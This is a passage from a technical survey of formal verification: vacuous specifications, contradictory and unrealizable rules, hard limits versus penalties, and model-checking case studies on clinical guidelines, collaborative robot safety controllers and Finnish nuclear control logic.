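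The best-known figure on how often this happens comes from Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design (quoted in Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*). They added that a vacuous pass always points to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The 20% is a rule of thumb from one company's hardware work, and the rate for medical rules could be quite different.

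The claim that a vacuous pass always indicates a problem seems too strong. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman observe that users find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless, and propose ranking the results by importance. If a hospital applies one set of rules to several pumps, a rule about a second drug channel will pass vacuously on every pump with one channel, and that result needs no repair. Vacuity checking has nonetheless become a standard step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

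The replacement test is simple when the part under test occurs once in the formula, but Gurfinkel and Chechik show that it is harder when the part is repeated. Under the original definition, adding unrelated propositions to a model could change the verdict on "if p is true now, it stays true at the next step" from vacuous to non-vacuous. They developed a definition that such additions don't affect, and it agrees with the original when the part occurs only once.

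Assumptions can make a proof vacuous too. If no run satisfies all of them, "assumptions → property" holds for every property. Dinh and Holvoet's paper contains an instance, probably a slip in the printed formula. To express that nothing blocks the drone from some time on, the formula requires three conditions to hold together for ever after: the drone is heading for a point, it has not yet visited all the points, and it is getting closer. The drone would have to approach an unvisited point for ever, which is impossible in one of the paper's two models, where distances are bounded whole numbers. The text suggests Dinh and Holvoet meant an implication, so that whenever the drone heads for an unvisited point, it gets closer. An engineer can catch such errors by using the checker to try to prove "false" from the assumptions. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

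Learned policies raise the same problem. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes an agent that crosses a grid to a goal without falling into any holes. One clause of its specification requires that if the agent ever enters a square marked *act*, it must later visit one marked *reset*. Two eight-move routes reach the goal. One passes through both squares, and the other avoids *act*. Both satisfy the formula with probability one and earn the same reward, but only the first ever does what the clause requires. To tell them apart, Bacchiani replaces *reset* with "false", which turns the clause into a ban on *act*, and checks which route still passes. Similarly, a treatment policy that satisfies a rule about allergic reactions with probability one may handle reactions correctly, or may never prescribe the drug that causes them.

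Weakening a clause, training again and comparing the two policies can give a misleading answer about whether the clause influenced the training. Bacchiani proves this for rewards that depend only on satisfying the formula. If some policy satisfies the stricter formula with certainty, it is also optimal under the weaker one, so any difference between the two trained policies might only reflect which of several equally good policies the training happened to find.

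### Contradictory rules

Some faults can be found from the formulas alone. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) distinguishes vacuity with respect to a model from vacuity without one. Vacuity without a model can arise when one rule prevents the condition that triggers another. For example, if one rule disables a pump's button during a pause and another requires an alarm when the button is pressed during a pause, the second rule never applies.

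Rules can also contradict each other outright. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss two requirements for an angle *a* in a railway system, with time in steps:

G[3,50] F[5,20] ( a ≥ 80 )

G[10,60] ( a ≥ 80 → G[20,40] ( a < 60 ) )

The first rule says that for every step between 3 and 50, the angle must be at least 80 at some point 5 to 20 steps later. The second says that if the angle is at least 80 at a step between 10 and 60, it must be below 60 from 20 to 40 steps later. Either rule can be satisfied alone, but they can't both be satisfied. Applied at step 5, the first rule requires the angle to be at least 80 at some step *s* between 10 and 25. The second then requires it to stay below 60 from *s*+20 to *s*+40. But the first rule, applied at *s*+15, requires it to be at least 80 at some step between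 *s*+20 and *s*+35.

A consistency check automates this reasoning by searching for a behaviour that satisfies all the rules at once. As *LTLGuard* (2026) describes for LTL, the checker returns either an example behaviour or a smaller set of rules that already conflict. An expert can see from the example whether the rules allow something unintended. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) treats formulas that are always true, and formulas that nothing can satisfy, as likely errors in translation from English. An example of an always-true formula is G ( dose → F dose ), which every pump satisfies because F ("eventually") includes the present.

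Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSat*, checked three rules for a crop-irrigation system. The flow must reach 50 litres a minute at some point between 10 and 40 time units after any moment in the first 100. Whenever it does, it must fall below 5 within 10 units and stay there for another 30. It must also stay below 100 litres a minute. Their tool found in under a second that the rules conflict and that the first two are responsible. The low period is as long as the window in which the flow must reach 50, so shortening the low period by one time unit would make the rules compatible.

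In the same work, Zamponi and colleagues found an error in the method of Melani and colleagues, whose tool saved time by skipping steps that should have produced no new conflict. Suppose that at every step from 0 to 5, *x* must be at least 0 either now or two steps later, and that *x* must be negative at steps 3 to 5. Since *x* is negative at step 3, the first rule requires it to be at least 0 at step 5, which contradicts the second rule. The old tool jumped from step 3 to step 5, moved the requirement to step 7 and accepted the rules. Melani and colleagues had published a proof that their method was correct. Zamponi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier method, wrote new proofs and formalised them in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A boundary's guarantee therefore also depends on whether the checking software is correct.

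### Rules that no controller can meet

Consistent rules may still be impossible to implement. Suppose a hospital wants the ten-minute lockout and also wants a dose to start within one minute of every press:

G ( press → F[0,1] dose )

The two rules pass a consistency check because both hold if the patient presses only once. But the pump doesn't control when the patient presses, and if the patient presses at minute 0 and again at minute 3, the pump has to break one of the rules. Computer scientists call a set of rules *realizable* if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does, so this set is unrealizable.

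Checking realizability is like solving a game. The environment chooses the inputs, here the presses, and the controller chooses the outputs. The software marks every state that breaks a rule as lost. It then works backwards, marking a state as lost if the environment has an input that leads to a lost state whatever the controller does. If the starting state is lost, no controller can satisfy the rules. For LTL, the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so engineers often restrict the formulas they use.

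The hospital could repair the pump rules by promising a prompt dose only for presses after the lockout, or by extending the deadline to ten minutes so that one delayed dose counts as the response to all the waiting presses. Assuming that the patient never presses early would also make the proof succeed, but the proof would then apply to almost no patients, because patients in pain do press early.

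A limit on the patient's condition is especially likely to be unrealizable, meaning that no controller can guarantee it. An insulin pump can always enforce a lockout between doses, because it can always withhold a dose. But it cannot guarantee that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL, because exercise or a missed meal can lower glucose even when the pump is off. Researchers working on sepsis treatment have encountered a limit on the patient's condition that no policy could satisfy. Software can help loosen such limits.

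### Absolute and probabilistic guarantees

An absolute guarantee covers every behaviour of the model, however unlikely. If the model includes even an extremely rare failure of the pump's clock, the lockout property is false. The engineer can assume a working clock and keep the absolute guarantee, or include the failure and prove a limit on its probability.

A limit on the probability of an early dose needs a time span. If the clock fails with a probability of one in a billion each minute, and every failure leads to an early dose, the chance of an early dose in three days is about four in a million. Over unlimited time that chance approaches certainty, so P≤0.000001 [ F early ] would fail however reliable the clock was. A useful requirement covers the length of one treatment. The result also depends on the failure rate in the model. If the true rate is ten times higher, the risk is also roughly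 ten times higher.

"With probability one" is slightly weaker than "always". A fair coin flipped forever eventually comes up heads with probability one, though an endless run of tails is possible. For a safety property in a finite model whose steps all have fixed probabilities, the two are equivalent. A violation takes a finite number of steps, each with a probability above zero, so if a violation is possible, the property holds with probability less than one.

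Whether an absolute or a probabilistic guarantee is more informative depends on the hazard. An absolute proof is usually better for software logic, where the same inputs reproduce the same fault. Sensors and patients vary at random, so absolute claims about them need worst-case margins like the limit of 110 above. A probabilistic claim can be less cautious, but it requires estimates of the probabilities.

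### The case for and against hard limits

A designer with an expert's limit can forbid violations or penalise them. The main argument for forbidding them is that a system will break a penalised rule when it estimates that the benefit outweighs the penalty. If an early dose carries a 50-point penalty and the controller estimates the benefit of relief for this patient at 60 points, it gives the dose, possibly only because its estimate is wrong. Even in a simple task, the policy with the highest task reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the rules. This is the case in one of Bacchiani's benchmarks, where a controller has to keep the water in a tank between two levels without switching the valve too often.

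Defenders of penalties are right that a large enough penalty amounts to a ban, provided that some policy can satisfy the rule and the penalty exceeds anything the system could gain by breaking it. But the designer has to know the largest possible gain, and a penalty deters less when the event it punishes is unlikely. A penalty of 50,000 points for an event with a probability of one in 10,000 lowers the system's average score by only 5 points.

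Violations of a hard limit are also easy to recognise. If the lockout requires at least ten minutes between doses, a nurse, a manufacturer or a court can see from the pump's log that two doses nine minutes apart broke it. With a weighted score, people have to agree on the weights before they can say whether anything went wrong.

Critics object to the same sharpness. The pump refuses a press at 9 minutes 50 seconds and accepts one ten seconds later, although the risk has hardly changed. It applies the same rule to a patient in agony and one who presses out of habit. Near a glucose limit of 70, sensor noise alone can change the result. Supporters answer that a well-chosen limit leaves a margin, so small differences near it matter little. They add that a soft limit can give a warning first, as in the open PCA pump specification. A robustness value also distinguishes near misses from gross violations.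 But a patient who could safely have had a dose at eight minutes must still wait, because the margin is too wide for them.

Hard limits can conflict in rare cases. Suppose an insulin pump must never give insulin while glucose is below 70 and must never suspend insulin for more than two hours. The second rule exists because a person with type 1 diabetes who goes too long without insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. If glucose stays below 70 for three hours, the pump has to break one of the rules. A controller that used penalties would choose the violation with the smaller penalty, but a controller with two hard limits and no fallback has no permitted action.

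Designers can handle conflicting rules by ranking them, so that the controller breaks the lower-ranked rule only when it cannot satisfy both. This settles every conflict in advance, but ignores the circumstances. If the glucose rule ranks higher, the controller withholds insulin at a reading of 69 however long the person has gone without it. Designers can also write exceptions into the formula, for instance by allowing a small insulin dose after two hours if the person has eaten. The rule stays hard and a checker can still prove it, but the expert has to foresee the case. Each exception also permits behaviour that the original rule forbade, and needs its own checks for vacuity and contradiction. For cases nobody foresaw, designers often let a clinician override the limit, but the proof does not cover the clinician's decision.

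Hard limits work best when they govern the system's own actions, when breaking them could do severe harm, and when a safe alternative is always available. The lockout meets these conditions reasonably well, since the pump can always wait and a nurse can treat severe pain in the meantime. A glucose floor meets them less well and may work better as a penalty combined with hard limits on insulin delivery. In either case the number has to be medically right, because an error in a hard limit is applied to every patient.

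## Model checking of clinical guidelines and decision support

A clinical guideline recommends tests and treatments, usually in a set order and under stated conditions. Researchers can therefore check it much as they would a program, for properties such as "every treatment eventually ends". But guidelines are written for people, so someone has to interpret them before a model checker can use them. Some of the faults reported in these studies come from that interpretation, and others from the guideline itself.

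### A jaundice guideline in Asbru

The European Commission funded Protocure, a project that brought computer scientists together with hospitals and the Dutch Institute for Healthcare Improvement. *Verification of medical guidelines by model checking* (Bäumler, Balser and colleagues, 2006) reports the project's study of an American guideline on jaundice in healthy newborns. A baby with jaundice has too much bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in the blood. The condition often clears without treatment, but very high bilirubin levels can damage the nervous system. Doctors treat it with phototherapy (light that helps the body get rid of bilirubin) and, in severe cases, with an exchange transfusion.

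The guideline is ten pages of text, tables and a flowchart. The team rewrote it as about 40 plans in Asbru, a language designed for medical procedures. Each plan contains actions, the conditions for starting, completing and aborting them, and "intentions", the goals the plan should achieve. Bilirubin and other values can change arbitrarily from one step to the next because the model doesn't describe how a baby's body works, so the check covers every possible course of the illness and many impossible ones.

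Some Asbru conditions depend on the past, for example on whether bilirubin has fallen between 4 and 6 hours after a plan started. To keep the model finite, Bäumler and colleagues replaced each timed condition with a proposition that takes a random value whenever new patient data arrive. The simplified model allows every behaviour the original allows, plus some that could never occur, so any property that holds for all behaviours of the simplified model also holds for the original. But a counterexample may be one of the impossible behaviours, so a person has to examine it.

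The team checked about 30 of the plans with the SMV model checker. They tested 360 structural properties, which any Asbru model should satisfy (for instance, every plan can start), and 40 medical properties taken from the intentions. Checking them all took 3.5 hours on an ordinary computer. The structural checks exposed several errors the modellers had made in the translation.

### Following a counterexample

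One of the medical properties concerns intensive phototherapy. In English, bilirubin must fall by at least 1 mg/dL between 4 and 6 hours after the treatment starts, or else the plan must abort. With shorter names for the propositions, the formula is

AG ( ( active ∧ settled ) → ( fallen ∧ ¬small ) )

AG means "in every state on every branch". *Active* is true while the plan is running, and *settled* is true once the plan has finished reacting to the latest data. *Fallen* means bilirubin in the 4-to-6-hour window is below its starting level, and *small* means the change is less than 1. The hours appear only in the definitions of these propositions. Taken literally, the formula is also false during the first four hours, before the window opens, so a counterexample that ends there is not evidence of a fault.

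SMV found a run in which bilirubin did not fall during the window and the plan carried on anyway. Bäumler and colleagues explain that the abort condition was too weak. The condition they print shows one way this can happen:

1. Ordinary phototherapy fails to lower a baby's bilirubin, although the level is below the range that calls for intensive phototherapy.
2. That failure is itself a permitted reason to start intensive phototherapy, so the plan starts.
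3. Six hours later, bilirubin has not fallen.
4. The plan can abort if the level is outside the intensive range and ordinary phototherapy has not failed. Here it has failed, so this ground does not apply.
5. The plan can also abort if intensive phototherapy has failed, but the model recognises such a failure only while bilirubin is in the intensive range. This ground does not apply either, and the treatment continues.

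Removing the range requirement from the second ground would fix this run. A doctor at the bedside would probably notice that the treatment wasn't working, but software following the Asbru model would not. Bäumler and colleagues attribute the gap to the modellers, who had overlooked such cases, so the counterexample does not show that the original guideline was wrong.

### A breast cancer guideline

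Protocure's breast cancer guideline was larger. *Model Checking of Asbru* (Dunets, Bäumler and colleagues, 2009) describes one chapter of it with 50 plans and 570 structural properties. SMV took about two minutes to compute the reachable states and another 20 to check the properties. The team considered only runs in which physicians do not put off a required action for ever, an environment assumption about the staff.

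One medical requirement was that someone discuss breast reconstruction with every patient before a mastectomy. The team expressed it with two flags that the model sets as it runs:

G ( ( ¬begun ∧ X begun ) → X observed )

The flag *observed* should record that the discussion has taken place, and it must already be true or become true at the step where the mastectomy begins. In the printed SMV code, it becomes true when the *mastectomy* is complete. A mastectomy can't be complete before it begins, so a checker using this code would report a violation even if every patient had had the discussion. The team's version for the theorem prover KIV refers to the right event, which suggests a copying error. The formula is correct in both versions, so a reviewer who read only the formula would miss the mistake.

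Dunets and colleagues conclude that verification tools should serve to find problems, not to show that a guideline is correct. They had found many anomalies even in models the modeller had carefully reviewed. There are also far too many possible properties to check them all.

### Adding medical background knowledge

A model of a guideline's steps contains little about how the treatments work. In *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools*, Hommersom, Lucas and van Bommel (2008) illustrate the problem with a guideline on type 2 diabetes for general practitioners. In simplified form, it has four steps, and the doctor moves to the next one when the current one fails:

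1. Diet.
2. A sulfonylurea drug if the patient's Quetelet index (body mass index) is at most 27, and a biguanide if it is higher.
3. Both drugs together, with a replacement for one of them if side effects occur.
4. Insulin, with or without tablets.

A checker given only these steps can confirm that a patient with an index of 30 tries a biguanide before insulin. It cannot confirm that the biguanide lowers blood glucose, because nothing in the model connects the drug to glucose. Nor can it tell whether two drugs are redundant without knowing what each one does. Hommersom and colleagues consider such checks difficult or impossible with the guideline text alone. They took the missing knowledge from physiology textbooks and wrote it in this form:

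( G drug ∧ condition ) → G ( effect₁ ∧ … ∧ effectₙ )

For example, a biguanide reduces the release of glucose from the liver while the patient takes it. Here "always" means a period long enough for the drug to work.

The quality criteria are a second layer of knowledge, about what counts as a good choice of treatment. Hommersom and colleagues borrowed their structure from abductive diagnosis, in which a doctor looks for a cause that would explain the symptoms. In their version, the treatment takes the place of the cause and, together with the background knowledge, should account for the intended improvement. A good guideline should also avoid redundant drugs and any treatment that is less effective than an alternative. They tested such criteria with OTTER, a program that searches for proofs, and MACE-2, which searches for a small model in which the claim is false. OTTER derives conclusions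 from axioms instead of exploring the states of a system, so this is theorem proving rather than model checking.

The results depend on the added knowledge and on what the simplified model leaves out. If the axioms overstate a drug's effect, the guideline can pass the check while patients' glucose stays high. In the original text, treatment with the sulfonylurea tolbutamide starts at 500 mg once a day and may rise to 1,000 mg twice a day. The simplified step has no doses, so checking this model would not reveal a maximum dose ten times too high. A hard limit on dosage needs a model that includes doses.

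Background knowledge also makes model checking harder. Dunets and colleagues tried to combine the diabetes guideline and a limited amount of such knowledge in a single SMV model, which became too large to check. For breast cancer, they instead wrote knowledge about daily medical practice as a temporal formula and used SMV to prove the property only for runs that satisfy it. The SMV term for this formula is "assertion", but it can describe a whole run rather than one point in a program. The formula serves as an environment assumption, so contradictory knowledge would make the proof vacuous.

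Protocure researchers also reused the breast cancer model to examine individual treatments. In *Using model checking for critiquing based on clinical guidelines*, Groot, Hommersom and colleagues (2009) wrote a patient's findings and treatment as CTL formulas and checked them against the model. If *P* stands for the findings and *a* for an action such as hormonal therapy, the action conflicts with the guideline when

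AX ( P → AG ¬a )

holds, meaning that no permitted course of treatment for such a patient includes it. Replacing AG ¬a with AF a gives the test for a mandatory action, one that every permitted course includes. An action that meets neither condition is optional. Groot and colleagues stress that doctors can have good reasons to depart from a guideline, so a conflict is only a prompt to look at the case again.

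### A stroke guideline in SPIN

University researchers worked with a hospital in Turin to develop GLARE, a system for writing and running clinical guidelines. *Model Checking for Clinical Guidelines* (Giordano, Terenziani and colleagues, 2006) proposes modelling GLARE guidelines in Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. *SPIN Model Checking for the Verification of Clinical Guidelines* (Terenziani, Giordano and colleagues) describes applying this approach to a stroke guideline.

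The model has four interacting parts: the guideline, the physician, the patient database and the outside world. When the guideline requires a piece of data, the model first checks the database. If it finds a value, the physician decides whether that value is still reliable. If there is no value or the physician rejects it, the outside world supplies a new one. The physician may choose any option the guideline permits, so the check covers every permitted choice. The stroke guideline constrains only the order of actions, so the model records whether the time of a measurement is known but not the time itself.

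One property was that the guideline never starts a recovery treatment after excluding it:

G ( excluded → ¬F started )

SPIN found a run that broke this rule. Terenziani and colleagues count it among several inconsistencies in the original guideline, so it is a different kind of finding from the jaundice fault. They do not list the steps of the run, so a reader can't tell how the reversal came about. The formula would also forbid a reversal that a doctor had good reason to make, perhaps after a new scan. To allow for that, an expert could write G ( excluded → ( ¬started W reassessed ) ), which keeps the treatment excluded unless someone reassesses the patient.

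The team also asked whether a hospital without angiography, an imaging test of the blood vessels, could use the guideline. They checked the formula F angiography, which is true if every run eventually requires the test. The counterexample was one run that completes the guideline without the test, but another patient's findings might still make angiography unavoidable. A checker given that patient's record can test whether a particular course of treatment is feasible for them.

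Guidelines with detailed schedules also need a check that their time constraints can all be met together. *A Hybrid Approach to the Verification of Computer Interpretable Guidelines* (Anselma, Bottrighi and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The patient has six cycles, each with 5 days of treatment followed by a 23-day gap. On each treatment day, the patient takes melphalan twice and prednisone once. The cycles take 6 × 28 = 168 days, which matches the stated total of 24 weeks. If the guideline had given a total of 20 weeks, no schedule could have satisfied it.

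To find such contradictions, their software writes each rule as a minimum and maximum time between two events, then combines the rules to get the tightest limits. If a minimum exceeds the corresponding maximum, the schedule is impossible. The software represents each repeated action once, with a rule for its repetition, so it doesn't have to list all 60 melphalan doses. Anselma and colleagues use this method alongside model checking, which they reserve for medical properties such as whether a guideline can handle a given type of patient.

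### A catheter guideline and property patterns

The jaundice and stroke projects both needed people who could write temporal logic. Pérez and Porres (2010), in *Authoring and verification of clinical guidelines*, tried to reduce that need with specification patterns. They collected 54 requirements from 19 papers and found that the vast majority fitted the catalogue of Dwyer and colleagues. Most of the exceptions claimed that something was possible, for instance that some course of treatment involves three actions in a given order. Pérez and Porres added patterns for these, such as

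EF ( p₁ ∧ EF ( p₂ ∧ EF p₃ ) )

SPIN accepts only LTL, which cannot express this formula. A user can instead check the claim that no such course exists, and a counterexample is the course they were looking for. This method does not work for formulas of the form AG EF p, because LTL can express neither the formula nor its negation.

Pérez and Porres applied the method to a Spanish hospital's guideline on infections from intravenous catheters. With a physician's help, they drew the guideline as a statechart, a diagram of states and the transitions between them. Software translated the diagram into more than 900 lines of Promela. One requirement was that the guideline must not prescribe stopping an empirical treatment (antibiotics given before the laboratory has identified the cause) that nobody has ordered. SPIN found a run that broke this requirement, and Pérez and Porres describe the problem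 as an inconsistency in the guideline's definition.

They also asked whether a patient with certain results on two tests could return to the state "not suspected of infection", and SPIN found a path. The translation replaces the conditions on transitions with true-or-false variables that can freely take either value, so a path through the model might combine values that no real patient could have. A physician should review such a path before relying on it, just as the jaundice team reviewed its counterexamples.

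Pérez and Porres report encouraging results with guidelines on obesity and on rubella in pregnancy, and with a laboratory procedure. They do not report the number of faults in each guideline, and neither do Bäumler and colleagues or Terenziani and colleagues. These studies therefore cannot show how common such faults are in published guidelines.

### Timing and numerical rules

The jaundice and stroke models removed exact times. That would be a serious loss in an emergency such as cardiac arrest, where resuscitation guidelines typically call for adrenaline every 3 to 5 minutes. Researchers have checked a computer system that guides staff through the treatment of cardiac arrest in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. If a clock *c* restarts with each dose, a rule against giving adrenaline too early could be

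AG ( next_dose → c ≥ 3 )

where *next_dose* is true at the moment of the second or any later dose, just before the clock restarts. The three minutes stay in the formula, where a doctor can see them, but as with the PCA pump, the proof would cover the system's instructions and not the moment when a nurse actually gives the injection.

Researchers have used SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers to check machine-readable decision support, which often consists of rules with numerical thresholds. These programs search for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Suppose one rule recommends metformin when a patient's kidney filtration rate is 30 or more, and another forbids it when the rate is 30 or less. A solver searching for a patient to whom both rules apply returns a rate of exactly 30. A tester who tried only 25 and 35 would miss the conflict. In *Reasoning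 about clinical guidelines based on algebraic data types*, Pérez later switched from SPIN to constraint logic programming, a related technique that also solves for unknown values.

An SMT solver can find this conflict without a sequence of states. But to check a rule about order, such as a test that must come before a drug, the engineer has to give the solver a separate copy of the variables for each step. The check then usually covers a fixed number of steps, unless the engineer also proves that the result holds for longer runs.

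### From faults to patient outcomes

In case studies, model checking has found faults in guidelines and their computer models, including some that careful readers had missed. The studies do not show that finding these faults reduces harm to patients. The jaundice fault could harm a baby only if a hospital used software based on the faulty model, the baby's illness followed the course in the counterexample, and nobody intervened. To measure a benefit, researchers would have to compare patients treated before and after the repair, or hospitals that use checked systems with hospitals that use unchecked ones.

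Later work can have the same gap. *Making Model Checking Usable & Accessible for HIT Workflows* (Mercer, Pierson and Butler, 2024) describes using SPIN to check a health information technology (HIT) system for monitoring patients at home. The workflow includes a phone app, AI software in the cloud and clinicians at their desks. The paper presents patient safety as an expected benefit of finding design faults before changes become too expensive.

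### Assertions and the GRACE score

Researchers can also use assertions to check decision support separately for each patient. According to *On the Application of Formal Methods to Clinical Guidelines* (Hommersom, 2008), the use of logical assertions to verify programs took off at the end of the 1960s with the work of Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare. A hospital could, for example, add an assertion to software that calculates the GRACE score, which uses age, heart rate, blood pressure and other measurements to estimate the risk of death after a heart attack or unstable angina. Cut-off values divide patients into risk groups.

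Near a cut-off, a small change in one measurement can move a patient into another group. On a common version of the scale, 140 points means intermediate risk and 141 means high risk, so a slightly faster pulse could move a patient from one to the other. An assertion can require the patient's result to be far enough from any such boundary. The software evaluates the assertion after calculating the score and, if it fails, warns the doctor that the classification is fragile. The check applies to one patient's data at the time of use, so it proves nothing in advance about other patients.

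Suppose a hospital runs this check on 500 patients and finds that 100 are near a boundary. If the score puts 50 of those 100 and 240 of the other 400 in the right risk group, the assertion has picked out the less reliable results. But it gives no warning for the other 160 patients in the wrong group. Their results are stable because they are far from every boundary, but the score may omit something important about their illness.

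### Types instead of temporal formulas

Designers can check expert rules without temporal logic, as in AnFiSA, a system for analysing genetic variants (differences in a person's DNA). Specialists write rules to pick out the few variants that might explain a disease. A rule language for AnFiSA, published in 2026, validates these rules at design time, whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

Its constraints are types, which specify what kind of value may appear in each part of a rule. In general, type checking can reject a rule that compares a gene's name with a number, before the rule is applied to any patient's data. This suits a task in which each variant either passes a filter or doesn't. Type checking doesn't guarantee the order or timing of actions, such as confirming a variant in the laboratory before reporting it. An ordinary type check also wouldn't detect a frequency threshold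 set at 10% instead of the intended 1%, since both are valid percentages.

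## Model checking of engineering systems and medical devices

People who model a clinical guideline have to decide much of what it means. Engineers who set limits for robots, reactors and aircraft often start from a firmer source, such as a law of physics, a published standard, a hazard analysis or a record of past failures, but they still have to turn it into a formula.

If a robot arm moves at up to 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop, and a person can walk towards it at 1.6 metres per second, they can close a gap of 0.5 × (1 + 1.6) = 1.3 metres before the arm is still. The distance limit has to apply to the motor command, because the arm keeps moving for half a second after the command ends. The rule is G ( driving → distance > 1.3 ), where *driving* is true while the controller commands motion.

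The table gives a simplified example for each source. Y means "at the previous step" and is one of several operators that refer to the past.

| Source | Limit | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The arm must be able to stop before a person reaches it | G ( driving → distance > 1.3 ) |
| Standard | A reactor must shut down on demand even if one component has failed | G ( demand → X shutdown ), in a model where any one component may fail |
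| Hazard analysis | The robot must stop if someone nears the active welder | G ( ( near ∧ welding ) → X stop ) |
| Operating experience | A flickering switch must not shut the plant down | G ( shutdown → ( signal ∧ Y signal ∧ YY signal ) ) |

The redundancy standard changes the model but not the formula. Experience with flickering switches adds a waiting time to the formula, which requires the signal to last three steps.

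### Robots that share a workbench

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) uses a work cell at a British factory, shared by an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder, to develop a method for generating a safety controller. In the cell, a range finder and a light barrier trigger an emergency stop if someone approaches the welder or reaches over the workbench while the machines are running. The generated controller can choose milder responses and restart the work afterwards.

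The method begins with a hazard log, a list of what can go wrong and what the controller must do about it. This one has four hazards for the controller to handle:

| Hazard | Response | Work resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the bench at the same time | Robot holds still | The operator has left the bench |
| Operator reaches the bench while the robot is elsewhere | Robot limits its force if it brings a workpiece | The operator has left the bench |
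| Operator enters the safeguarded area while a machine is active | Welder off, robot adapts its speed to the distance | The operator has left and acknowledged a notice |
| Operator is close to the welding spot while both machines work | Welder off, robot holds still | The operator has left and someone has reset the cell |

The log also lists three accidents: a hard collision with the arm, any contact with the moving arm, and injury from sparks. The robot's responses are operating modes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, so the expert judgment lies mainly in matching modes to hazards.

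Gleirscher (2020), in *YAP*, describes the tool that turns the log into commands for PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities. The result is a Markov decision process in which the operator, the machines and the controller all take actions. The hazard at the welding spot, for example, goes through these stages:

1. The range finder reports someone close while the welder is on, and the hazard becomes active.
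2. The controller stops both machines and displays a notice telling the operator to leave.
3. Once the range finder no longer reports anyone close, the hazard counts as mitigated.
4. When the operator has left the safeguarded area, the controller clears the notice and work resumes.

The model also includes human and sensor errors. There is a 10% chance that the operator enters the cell knowing that the machines are active, a 5% chance that the range finder misses the operator, and a 20% chance that an undetected hazard leads to an accident. If every such entry led to the welding spot, missed detections would cause an accident on 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1% of occasions. Gleirscher and Calinescu had no factory data and call these probabilities best guesses.

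Many states allow several actions, and PRISM searches for a policy that chooses among them to get the best total score, for instance for output or risk reduction. It can then check formulas on that policy, such as P>p [ G ¬mishap ], which requires the probability that a production cycle is free of accidents to exceed a chosen level *p*.

One of the controller requirements is that it detect every hazard immediately. The published formula has the form

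AF ( sensed → AX active )

where *sensed* means that the sensor reports the hazard and *active* that the controller has registered it. AF requires the part in brackets to become true at some point on every branch. It is already true in the first state, when nobody is near the machines and *sensed* is false, so even a controller that ignored every hazard would pass. The English description calls for AG, "in every state", and the printed version is probably a slip.

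Gleirscher and Calinescu tested the method on growing hazard logs by building seven models, adding one entry at a time. The largest models had about 22,000 states, and PRISM found each policy in less than a minute. For every state in which the controller had sensed a hazard, they then calculated the probability of ¬mishap W safe, meaning that no accident happens before the cell is safe again.

| What the policy maximises | Models (of 7) with no accident after a sensed hazard | Worst result in the other models |
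|---|---|---|
| Use of the controller, with an operator who keeps triggering it | 4 | An accident is certain from some states |
| Productivity | 3 | An accident is certain from some states |
| Effectiveness of the controller, with little nuisance | 6 | 5% chance of an accident |

The productivity policies had no limit on risk, although the method allows one. Their results show what can happen when a policy optimizes a score without a hard limit.

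The six perfect results are weaker than they look. The calculation starts after the sensor has detected the hazard, so it leaves out the 5% of cases in which the range finder fails. A policy also fixes every open choice in the model, including the operator's. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that the controller is safe only relative to those choices, so an operator who moved differently could still get hurt.

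In *Verification of deciding requirements*, Gleirscher and Calinescu tell other engineers that the evaluation covers up to seven concurrent hazards. Three of the seven are the accidents from the log, and the model has no specific response to two of them. Their guidance states three assumptions about the environment: the sensors reliably track who is where, operators behave within reasonable limits, and the machines respond accurately to signals, for example by reacting to a stop signal within milliseconds.

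The 2020 evaluation took place entirely in the model, but a real cell runs program code, which could differ from the policy that PRISM checked. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) addresses this gap by generating both the code and a set of tests for it. The researchers planted errors in the code to see whether the tests would catch them. Code that passes the tests is correct under certain assumptions about how it was implemented, but the tests don't cover the sensors or the operator.

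### Nuclear control software in Finland

VTT, a state-owned research company, has checked the control logic of Finnish nuclear plants since 2008. It examined protection systems at the Olkiluoto 3 reactor for the nuclear regulator, and seven systems at the Loviisa plant for the plant's operator during a renewal. It also checked early design diagrams for Hanhikivi 1, a planned plant that the utility later cancelled. The logic comes as diagrams of connected blocks, which analysts rebuild as a model for NuSMV, an open-source model checker.

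*Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021), where "I&C" means instrumentation and control, reports that VTT had found 66 confirmed design faults by 2020. Some led to redesign, including changes to the Loviisa reactor trip system, which shuts the reactor down. Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), gives the newest count, more than a hundred, but that count combines nuclear and railway projects.

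Of the 66 faults, 22 could make equipment start or stop without a valid reason, which engineers call spurious actuation. Another 20 depended on timing to the millisecond. In 18, a main cause was an operator doing the wrong thing or acting at the wrong moment. In one disguised example, an operator presses a reset button while the temperature is still high, and the system then keeps its high set point after the temperature returns to normal. Assuming that operators behave reasonably might have hidden this fault. VTT's models let such inputs vary freely, so they also produce some scenarios that would hardly ever occur.

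The total therefore doesn't measure danger. VTT estimated possible effects ranging from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function. Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman (2021), in *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation*, decline to rate the 57 faults found by 2019, because another system might prevent the harm. Still, these faults were in real designs, so they carry more weight than modellers' own errors. The regulator also told VTT that some such defects may be impractical to find on a test bench or plant simulator.

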